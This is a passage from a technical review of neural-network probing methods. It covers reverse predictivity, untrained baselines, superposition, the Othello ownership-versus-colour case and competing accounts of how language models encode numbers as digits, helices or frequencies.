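The proof resembles the argument for why opinion polls work. If the random functions ψ are of a rich enough kind, a factor equals an average over all possible functions of that kind, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

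z(x) = E[β ψ(x)].

A layer with d random units contains a random sample of these functions. The expected squared error of the sample average is at most K²R²/d, where K is an upper limit on the size of the functions and R measures how hard the factor is to build from them. Doubling the number of units halves this limit. An irregular factor has a large R and needs many more units than a smooth one.

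The theorem guarantees only that good probe weights exist. Training must still find them from a limited number of labelled examples, and real layers may not be wide enough for the theorem to matter. Researchers can check whether it matters in practice by running the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. This untrained-network baseline differs from a control task, which keeps the trained network and randomises the labels.

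### Predicting the activation from the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the probe. They fit the best linear prediction of the activation from the factors and measure how much of the activation's variance it explains:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

This quantity, called reverse predictivity, is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. Suppose that an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, two of which hold the two factors exactly. A linear probe recovers the factors perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02 because the factors account for only 2 per cent of the variance.

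The highest possible score depends on how the variance is spread. With r independent factors, a linear prediction can cover at most r directions, so the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions that vary most:

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁ is the variance along the first principal component, λ₂ the variance along the second and so on. In the example, every direction varies equally, so the ceiling is also 0.02 and the factors reach all of it. If the other 98 per cent of the variance were in just two coordinates, the ceiling would be 0.98 and the factors would reach about a fiftieth of it.

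The number codes show what the two versions of the score can distinguish. The target here is the value of a whole number from 0 to 99.

| Encoding | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two one-hot digits | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| One coordinate per number | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Circle of period 100 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

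The reverse R² distinguishes the magnitude code from the digit code, which the ordinary probe for the value could not do. Dividing by the ceiling removes this difference, because the digit code spreads its variance evenly over 18 directions and the value therefore accounts for as much variance as any single direction can. The division makes networks with different spectra easier to compare, but here it discards the information that would have identified the format.

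Reverse predictivity also depends on scale. If the two factors in the earlier example had ten times the amplitude, the reverse R² would rise from 0.02 to 0.67. The next layer could cancel this change by dividing its weights for those coordinates by ten, leaving the network's output unchanged. If format depends on what the rest of the network responds to, two activations with the same format can have very different reverse R² values.

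Kutluozen and colleagues add two more tests. The first, spectral concentration, rescales the r principal components with the most variance to equal variance and measures how much of them is linear in the factors. It is near 1 if the leading directions represent the factors. For the second test, the researchers train a probe under one condition and apply it under another. They reason that a direction that really represents position should still do so when the picture's style changes.

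### From a simulation to vision models

In the simulation, two factors varied independently between −1 and 1. A fixed layer turned them into 256 random cosines, which were the only input to a small non-linear network. Kutluozen and colleagues compared networks they had trained to report the factors to networks with random weights.

A linear probe recovered the factors almost perfectly from the random networks once they were about 100 units wide. The reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2 in these networks, compared with 0.99 in trained ones. The network may contribute little to the 0.2, because a linear function of the factors already explains 0.25 of the variance of the cosines that the network receives as input.

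The 0.99 came from networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, trained networks of 1,024 units had a reverse R² of 0.78, though their forward R² was still 1.00. A network needs large weights to read a factor from a direction with little variance, so the penalty favours encoding the factors in directions with high variance. Both kinds of network output the factors equally well, so the reverse R² reflects a difference in layout that doesn't show in their outputs.

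Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. They built SVG-World, a set of 20,000 cartoon scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the factors are the twelve coordinates of their positions. A linear probe recovered these positions from the CLS token, the model's 768-number summary of each image, with an R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy of the model. In the underwater scenes, the trained model reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the untrained one 5 per cent.

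The forward comparison depended on how strongly the probe penalized large weights. With a fixed penalty, the untrained network scored 0.33. Its activations have much less variance than the trained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to read them and is penalized more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty for each network by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while the trained score rose only to 0.91. Researchers who don't tune the probe separately for an untrained baseline may greatly overstate what training contributed.

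Both scores are well below what the theorem allows for very wide random layers. Training clearly helped with the animals, which are small and which the untrained network mostly missed.

The results were mixed on three standard sets of single-object images. The table gives the figures for DINOv3's CLS token, untrained copies, and the raw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Images | Forward R²: trained | untrained | pixels | Reverse R²: trained | untrained | pixels |
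|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, training made the factors easier to read but reduced their share of the variance. On 3D Shapes, linear probe scores didn't distinguish the trained network from the untrained ones, but the untrained ones had a much higher reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this higher value to the untrained activations having only a few effective dimensions. When one object moves or changes colour against a plain background, its position and colour account for much of the variation between images, so even an untrained network can score highly if its activations stay close to its input.

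The pixel columns are more damaging than this explanation suggests. Raw pixels gave a better linear readout than the trained network on every set except MPI3D. A probe can roughly locate an object by weighting each pixel by its position in the picture, much as it reads the value from one coordinate per number. The trained network's reverse R² also did not clearly exceed that of the pixels on any of the four sets. The trained network did have a tenfold advantage on SVG-World, but over a scrambled network, and the scrambling had hidden information that was already plain in the image.

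The pattern was different for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, whose reverse R² was above the untrained level on dSprites and MPI3D but far below it on 3D Shapes. In two of the six combinations of model and dataset, whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher depended on how the factors were coded. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained network scored 0.56 lower than the untrained one when cyclic factors were coded as sines and cosines, but 0.08 higher when every factor was coded as a plain number. On photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, the results were closer to those on SVG-World, with trained models reaching 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling and untrained ones 7 to 11 per cent.

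For the test across styles, Kutluozen and colleagues averaged DINOv3's activations over the patches of each image. When they trained and tested a probe on one style, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91. When they tested it on the other style, the correlation fell to 0.65. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between the two networks barely changed. They consider this the strongest sign that the model has learned position itself.

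That reading is plausible for DINOv3 but less plausible as a general rule. An untrained copy of CLIP transferred between the styles almost as well as the trained model, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34. Correlation is also a lenient measure because it ignores errors of scale. After Kutluozen and colleagues corrected the scale using half of the new images, the CLS probe for DINOv3 had an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

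They conclude that trained vision models fall between the two layouts, and doubt that anyone should expect a general-purpose model to be a linear world model of factors a researcher happened to choose. Results from three DINOv3 models fit this view. From the smallest model to the largest, the forward R² on SVG-World rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, as if the extra capacity went mostly to things other than the chosen factors.

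They acknowledge limits to their tests, which are all linear. A network that encodes a factor faithfully along a curve therefore gets a low score, as the circle code does in the table of number codes. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also give little weight to factors that occur rarely or occupy directions with little variance. A low score rules out only a linear world model of the named factors, and a high score doesn't establish one.

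### Does variance mark importance?

Reverse predictivity is useful evidence about a network's own encoding scheme only if the features the network uses account for much of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that they do.

One paper describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was a linear function of the input and the other a complicated non-linear function. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. The same kind of linear readout could recover both answers from its last hidden layer, and the network used them in the same way. Yet the linear answer explained more than 50 per cent of that layer's variance, and the non-linear answer about 5 per cent.

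The network relies on the hard answer for half of its task, but a researcher who computed the reverse R² for that answer alone would get about 0.05 and might mistake the answer for a readable by-product. Looking at single units would not have corrected the mistake, because even the units that carried information about the hard answer tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order in which networks learn features. They usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance in their representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more of the variance.

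The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a non-linear feature in many ways. For example, to compute "exactly one of a and b is true", one network could have a unit for "a but not b" and another for "b but not a", and add them. A second network could have units for "a or b" and "a and b", and subtract the second from the first. The first pair of units has the same values when both are true as when neither is, while the second pair has the same values for a alone as for b alone, so neither pair can be computed from the other. A wide network may use several such schemes at once, which spreads the feature's variance over many directions that a linear prediction from the final answer doesn't capture.

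The same experiments show a limit of untrained baselines. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Crediting the trained network only with features that a probe could not read from its untrained copy would have discounted the easy feature, even though the network was trained to use it and it dominated the trained network's activations. An untrained baseline shows whether training was needed to make a feature readable, but not whether the network relies on that feature.

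Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every step is correct even though the patterns in memory bear no visible relation to the numbers they encode. Nobody suggests that trained networks do this, but the example shows that computation in general does not require variance and importance to be correlated.

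### Comparing several features at once

The objection matters less when researchers use reverse prediction to compare features. *Probing artificial neural networks* recommended this comparison in 2021, arguing that if two sets of features are equally easy to decode, the set that explains more of the activation's variance is probably closer to the underlying representation. The paper calls a reverse probe an encoder.

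In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into an "encoding probe", which predicts activations from several sets of features together. They leave out one set at a time, refit the probe and record how much the unexplained variance rises, which measures what that set contributes beyond the others. This also deals with the worry that a probe for parts of speech merely recognises words. If parts of speech still improve the prediction when word identity is already included, word recognition can't be the whole explanation.

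One test of the encoding probe used wav2vec2, a speech model, and recordings of people reading books aloud. An ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. In the encoding probe, however, both speech sounds and general acoustic properties contributed more than the speaker's identity did, so the linear probe's higher accuracy for speakers does not show that the speaker matters more to the model.

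The contrast was sharpest after Shen and colleagues trained a copy of the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, leaving out the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance almost to 1, while leaving out the speech sounds barely changed it. An ordinary probe could still read the speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline, even though they encoded little besides the speaker's identity.

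They also tested BERT. Leaving out either the grammatical features or the word vectors made the prediction worse, though the word vectors contributed more. This is better evidence than a structural probe's score because it controls for one obvious shortcut, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses the grammar.

The reliability of such rankings depends on the features. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, a set with more dimensions can explain more variance simply because it is more detailed. When they replaced the probability of each speech sound with a single label for the most likely one, the same information explained less variance. The extreme case is a set that lists every letter in a sentence. *Probing artificial neural networks* observes that such a set would probably outperform any set of grammatical labels, but that the result would be uninformative. In the number example, a hundred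 features that each mark one number predict every code perfectly. The comparison is informative only between similarly detailed sets, such as the value and the square of the value, or digits in two different bases.

### Has the network done anything to its input?

If a linear probe can succeed on raw pixels, then it might succeed on a network's activations only because the network passes along its input unchanged. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) examines a case where this possibility overturns a published conclusion.

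In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) asked whether networks represent uncertainty. Suppose that two noisy signals carry information about an object's position, and that their reliability varies from trial to trial. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable signal. The posterior is the probability of each position given both signals, and its width shows how uncertain the estimate is. Orhan and Ma trained ordinary networks to give only the estimate, then froze the hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third signal. The larger network combined all three signals almost optimally, which required information about how reliable the first two were. Orhan and Ma took this as evidence that the hidden layer encodes the width of the posterior.

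Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that only copied the two signals would pass the same test, since the posterior can be computed from them. They call the mistake of concluding from such a test that the layer encodes the posterior the readout fallacy. Their own test requires that the posterior be decodable from the layer and that the original input not be, because a network that had computed a posterior would not need the rest of the input. They trained large non-linear probes to decode both and compared each network with two reference networks, one that copies its input and one that stores a posterior.

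The trained networks passed the first part and mostly failed the second. Inputs were about as easy to recover from them as from the copying network, though in a rearranged form. Small recurrent networks that tracked a moving object also fell short of the reference, even with only five hidden units, too few to keep the whole history.

Requiring a network to discard the input is severe, because it might need the details later. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard. The network may keep any information as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior directly. They tested for this linear format by comparing a linear probe for the posterior with a non-linear one. If the linear probe does as well, the posterior is encoded linearly.

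When both signals concerned the same quantity, the linear probe did as well, but so did a linear probe on the copying network. The input signals, modelled on nerve cells, already had a linear layout. In a harder task, where the network had to add two quantities, the trained network's layout was more linear than its input's. However, the gap between the two probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks, so a layer of random weights was enough to produce a similar gap. Neither result shows that the network learned a linear format. The tasks are small, and Kalburge and Lengyel chose them because the true posterior is known, so the finding may not carry over to large models.

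An untrained network is an imprecise baseline for such comparisons, because it differs from the trained one in many respects at once. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) offers a more precise one. It measures how much of each layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, in nine image-recognition networks. The best predictor of this amount was how much the layer had to compress its input, measured by the number of directions in which the input actually varies relative to the number of output channels. Training increased the amount reconstructed in some networks and reduced it in others.

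To find out why, they gave a random layer one property of the trained layer at a time. Copying the directions that the trained weights pick out (their singular vectors) made more of the input recoverable in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how strongly the weights amplify each direction, or how often the units are active, tended to make less of it recoverable. The overall effect of training may therefore be small because larger effects cancel. Similar partial controls for ordinary probes would show whether a factor's readability depends on the directions a layer has learned to pick out or only on the layer's general statistics.

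### Linear formats that defeat a linear probe

A linear probe can succeed too easily, but it can also fail to detect features that the network encodes linearly.

Under superposition, a network can encode features linearly even though no linear map can recover them all. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies activations of the form y = Wz, where each feature in z adds its own vector in proportion to its strength. Because there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can undo W, and recovering the features requires using the fact that few are active at a time.

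Three features in two dimensions can show the problem. Suppose that their vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), that each has a strength between 0 and 1, and that exactly two are present in each input. A researcher wants to detect when the first feature's strength exceeds 0.5. Every example in her training data happens to contain either the first and second features or the second and third. A probe that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 is right on all of these examples, because that coordinate equals the first feature's strength when the feature is present and is never above zero when it is absent.

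When the first and third features occur together, at strengths 0.9 and 0.6, the activation is (0.3, −0.6), and the probe's output for the first feature is weak. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses three-quarters of the cases it should detect in this new combination. The activation still contains the information, because (0.3, −0.6) lies between the vectors for the first and third features, and no other combination of two features with positive strengths produces it. But a decoder must identify which features are active before it can compute their strengths, and that step is not linear.

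In this example, the forward probe fails but reverse prediction succeeds, because a linear function of all three feature strengths predicts the activation exactly, giving a reverse R² of 1. But the researcher has to know all three features. If she had labels only for the first, she would find that it explains a modest share of the variance and that its probe is unreliable.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. If the unknown constants in the relevant formulas are set to 1, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the features, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations with around 4,000 dimensions, so on these assumptions the features would be stored linearly, but linear probes would mostly fail to recover them.

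They tested this on artificial data in which some combinations of features never occurred during training. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the few active features behind each activation, was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations when it was given the true vectors, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the vectors from the data, it beat linear probes by 92 per cent to 83 per cent with up to 500 features, but fell behind them as the number of features grew. Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes, mainly because they had learned the wrong vectors. Giving the autoencoders a better way to find the active features didn't help.

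There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent, a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6 and a sparse autoencoder 94.6. None of these tasks withholds a combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. Superposition can break linear probes in principle and in simulations, but how often it does so in real models is unknown. A linear probe might fail in a real model because the code is curved, because it is linear but crowded, or because the model doesn't encode the feature at all.

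## How the choice of variables decides the verdict

A linear probe can also fail because its target is the wrong variable. The best-known case is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, one team concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. A year later, another team trained linear probes on different labels and recovered the board from the same network almost perfectly.

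### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which hold discs at the start. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

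In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, and the network learned to predict the next one. It had no information about the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because they also trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

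Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on 20 to 23 per cent of squares, depending on the layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Small non-linear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares after the seventh layer. On the untrained network they were wrong on at least 25 per cent, so the probes alone couldn't account for the improvement. They concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

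To test whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe predicted a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce.

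This was good evidence that the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves. Later work has not overturned that conclusion, but the conclusion about the format in which the network encodes the board was wrong.

### The same network with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With Black to move, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours". On the next turn the labels swap, even for discs that haven't changed. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

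| Probe and target | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The linear black/white probe was 62.2 per cent accurate at layer 0 and never exceeded 75 per cent. The mine/yours probe reportedly reached 90.9 per cent at layer 0, yet in another test a probe on the embedding alone distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with only 76.8 per cent accuracy. The mine/yours row may therefore be offset by one layer from the others, but this doesn't affect the main result.

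Nanda and colleagues also made simpler edits. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for edits guided by the non-linear probe. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

### Why the verdict changed

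Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for m and another for t, and the four combinations are equally common. Black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square. Since c = m × t, the average of c × m equals the average of t, and the average of c × t equals the average of m. Both are zero, so colour is uncorrelated with either coordinate. A linear probe trained by least squares, or with the usual loss for classifiers, therefore gives both coordinates a weight of zero and predicts even odds for every disc.

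A cut-off placed by hand could classify three of the four combinations correctly, since a straight line can separate any one combination from the other three. Ordinary training doesn't find this line, because its loss heavily penalises confident mistakes on the fourth combination. A non-linear probe can get all four right by learning to multiply m by t.

The argument also works in reverse. If the network stored colour and turn, ownership would be their product, c × t, and a linear probe would fail to recover it. Failure on one target and success on the other are therefore more informative together than either result is alone.

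Because t is +1 or −1, anyone who knows t can convert m into c and back. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of the same form, in which a translation replaces one of two binary variables with whether the two are equal and loses no information. The two descriptions of the Othello network therefore contain the same information, and the layout is the only reason to prefer the one in terms of ownership.

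Ownership also suits the task, because a legal move traps "yours" pieces between "mine" pieces whichever player is moving. The network can therefore use one rule for both players. If it encoded colour instead, it would need two rules and a way to choose between them. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, with the player alternating each turn, which fits this explanation.

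They say the case shows the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects, as Newton's law of gravity might require. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly.

### Why both interventions worked

The two teams' edits worked about equally well, although the teams assumed different variables. An edit doesn't change whose turn it is, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The edits' success therefore can't show which variable the network stores.

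Researchers could test whether the network encodes a disc's colour or its ownership by copying part of the activation between positions with different players to move. Suppose they take the part for one square from a position where Black is to move and the square holds a black disc, and copy it into a position where White is to move. The network should still treat the disc as black if that part encodes colour, but as white if it encodes whether the disc belongs to the player to move.

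### What empty squares do to the score

Most of the linear black/white probe's reported 75 per cent accuracy can come from identifying empty squares, which requires no information about colour. After k moves, 60 − k of the 64 squares are empty, so over a whole game about 47 per cent of squares are empty on average. They are easy to identify, because a square outside the centre is empty until its name appears in the list of moves and occupied from then on. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 47 + 26.5 = 73.5 per cent.

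In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) retested the original network and compared the probes with a floor, the score that a simple description of the input can reach. In the richest description, Garg included who had placed each disc and when, but did not compute which discs had changed colour. The middle column below gives Garg's accuracies. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on occupied squares consistent with them, except for the floor, whose accuracy on those squares Garg measured directly.

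| Predictor | All squares (%) | Occupied squares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 46 | 0 |
| Floor for black/white | 80 | 64 |
| Linear probe, black/white | 74.5 | 53 |
| Non-linear probe, black/white | 89.2 | 80 |
| Linear probe, mine/yours | 98.6 | 97 |

The linear black/white probe was less accurate than a baseline that used the moves but ignored every capture. For mine/yours, this baseline scored 81 per cent, and the linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between that and a perfect score. This is clearer evidence than the raw 99 per cent that the network computes captures and makes the result linearly readable.

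Garg's non-linear probe was less accurate than the earlier ones, probably because it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. The linear mine/yours probe reached nearly 99 per cent accuracy with no more data than that.

The floor also helps because the untrained-network baselines disagree. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71 to 73 per cent on a random network, about what a probe would score if it knew only which squares were empty. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37 per cent. Always answering "empty" would score higher, so their figure is a poor guide to what a random network contains.

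Other follow-up work has mostly supported the linear account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a study that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders to study how the original network detects rule violations.

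The network may also use variables other than ownership. Nanda and colleagues could linearly decode which discs the latest move had flipped. Late in the game, the network often identified legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

### Digits, helices and frequencies

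Several accounts of how language models encode numbers seem to compete. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the models' mistakes. Asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong on 6 per cent of pairs if that digit was the units, 3 per cent if it was the tens and 8 per cent if it was the hundreds. If the model were comparing noisy estimates of the numbers' sizes, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

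They therefore tested whether each decimal digit has its own circle. For a digit d, a linear map from the activation had to predict the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

and the angle of the predicted point gave the digit. They trained these probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Mistral splits numbers into single digits before processing them, but Llama has one token for each number up to 999, so its tokens don't impose digits on it.

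Most probes for digits in other bases, from 2 to 14, scored no more than 20 per cent. Base 2 was at a disadvantage because it needs eleven correct digits for these numbers, whereas base 10 needs four. But bases 13 and 14 need only three and still scored poorly, so the number of digits doesn't explain why base 10 did best. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence against a magnitude code, because it has to distinguish angles less than a fifth of a degree apart, while a probe for one decimal digit has steps of 36 degrees.

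The intervention evidence is also fairly weak. Levy and Geva reversed the part of the activation that encoded one digit, which should shift the digit by 5 and turn 375, for example, into 325. When Llama was then asked to add zero to the number, it gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and about half its answers were close. A comparable linear edit succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that the circles have a causal role but allow that the model may also encode the number in other ways.

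Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a helix instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term traces a straight line, and each pair of terms after it traces a circle. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations. The period 100 was chosen partly for its strength and partly because people count in tens.

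To test the fit, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for another number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. They compared the helix with the whole activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows each method's effect in GPT-J, at its best layer, as a percentage of the effect of the whole activation:

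| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the helix clearly beat the polynomial and the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. But the principal components did better on three of the other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the helix may leave out structure the model uses there.

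A third account describes numbers by their frequency components. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that these components were critical for addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2 and found preliminary signs of them in larger models. Levy and Geva report that it also found different roles for low and high frequencies. This account is the closest to the helix, which consists of four frequencies and a line.

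### One code or three?

The accounts largely agree about the units digit. It repeats every ten numbers, so Levy and Geva's circle for the units is the same as the helix's circle of period 10. Any pattern over the ten digits, including a one-hot code, is a constant plus waves of period 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so the frequency account doesn't describe a separate layout here, but researchers can test how strongly the model uses each period.

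The two accounts differ about the tens. In the digit account, every number from 30 to 39 has the same position on the tens circle, three-tenths of the way round. On the helix's circle of period 100, the position changes with every number, so 37 is 37 hundredths of the way round.

Levy and Geva's probes could hardly detect this difference. A tens probe fitted to the period-100 circle would learn to turn every point back by 4.5 hundredths of a circle, the average contribution of the units. It would then place 30 at 2.55 tenths and 39 at 3.45, which both round to 3. The same happens in every group of ten, so the probe would be right for every number from 0 to 99. A helix fitted to a model with separate digit circles would also look convincing, because the period-100 circle accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the tens circle.

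Mistakes in addition don't distinguish the two either. If the short-period circles fix the units digit and noise disturbs the period-100 circle, the answer will be wrong by a multiple of ten, just as it would be if the tens digit were misread. A half-turn of either tens circle also changes 37 to 87. The helix might explain why so many of the units edits failed, because adding 5 switches a number between odd and even, and editing only the period-10 circle would leave the period-2 component unchanged. But this wouldn't explain why the tens edits succeeded no more often than the units edits, since adding 50 leaves all the short-period components unchanged.

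These models most likely have a periodic code tied to base 10, along with some magnitude information. The evidence doesn't settle whether the code for the tens digit changes in steps or continuously. Neither paper tested the other's layout against its own, although a fair comparison would be easy, since two digit circles and two circles of periods 10 and 100 both use four functions of the number. A good test would be to compare the distances between the activations for 30, 39 and 40.

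### Days on a circle and beliefs on a curve

Researchers can also reach different verdicts about the same circle. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced round a perfect circle. A linear probe that predicts the day's number, from 1 to 7, has an R² of 0.66, close to the 0.61 for the circle of a hundred numbers. If the probe instead predicts the sine and cosine of the day's angle, the R² is 1. Seven linear probes that each detect one day are also perfect, because a straight line can separate any corner of a regular heptagon from the other six. A researcher who ran only those seven probes might report seven separate features.

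*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a similar case with a continuous variable. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined how the model encoded its estimate of the mean. The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. A classifier with one linear probe for each of nine means was 87 per cent accurate in the first layer and 99 per cent accurate in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 transferred only to nearby pairs of means and became less accurate further along the curve.

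They therefore describe the mean as linearly represented by a family of probes, but reject a single direction for it. These statements are consistent, but a reader could take either one as the verdict.

The choice of variable affects some verdicts much more than others. If a network gives each number from 0 to 99 a different activation vector, a researcher can project these vectors onto a random direction and define a new variable as each number's position along it. The positions will almost certainly all differ, so the new variable identifies the number, and a linear probe recovers it perfectly by construction. Some variable equivalent to the number is therefore trivially linearly decodable. Verdicts about the shape of the activations depend less on the choice of labels, because relabelling cannot move points on a circle onto a straight line, but they still depend on which inputs the researcher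 varies.

### Comparing rivals fairly

The random-direction example is a good reason to choose the variables before seeing the results. Garg recommends stating the target, the simple baseline and the full input before looking at any probe scores. For questions about format, researchers should also write down the rival layouts and what each predicts. In the Othello case, the list would have included colour and ownership, each with a linear probe.

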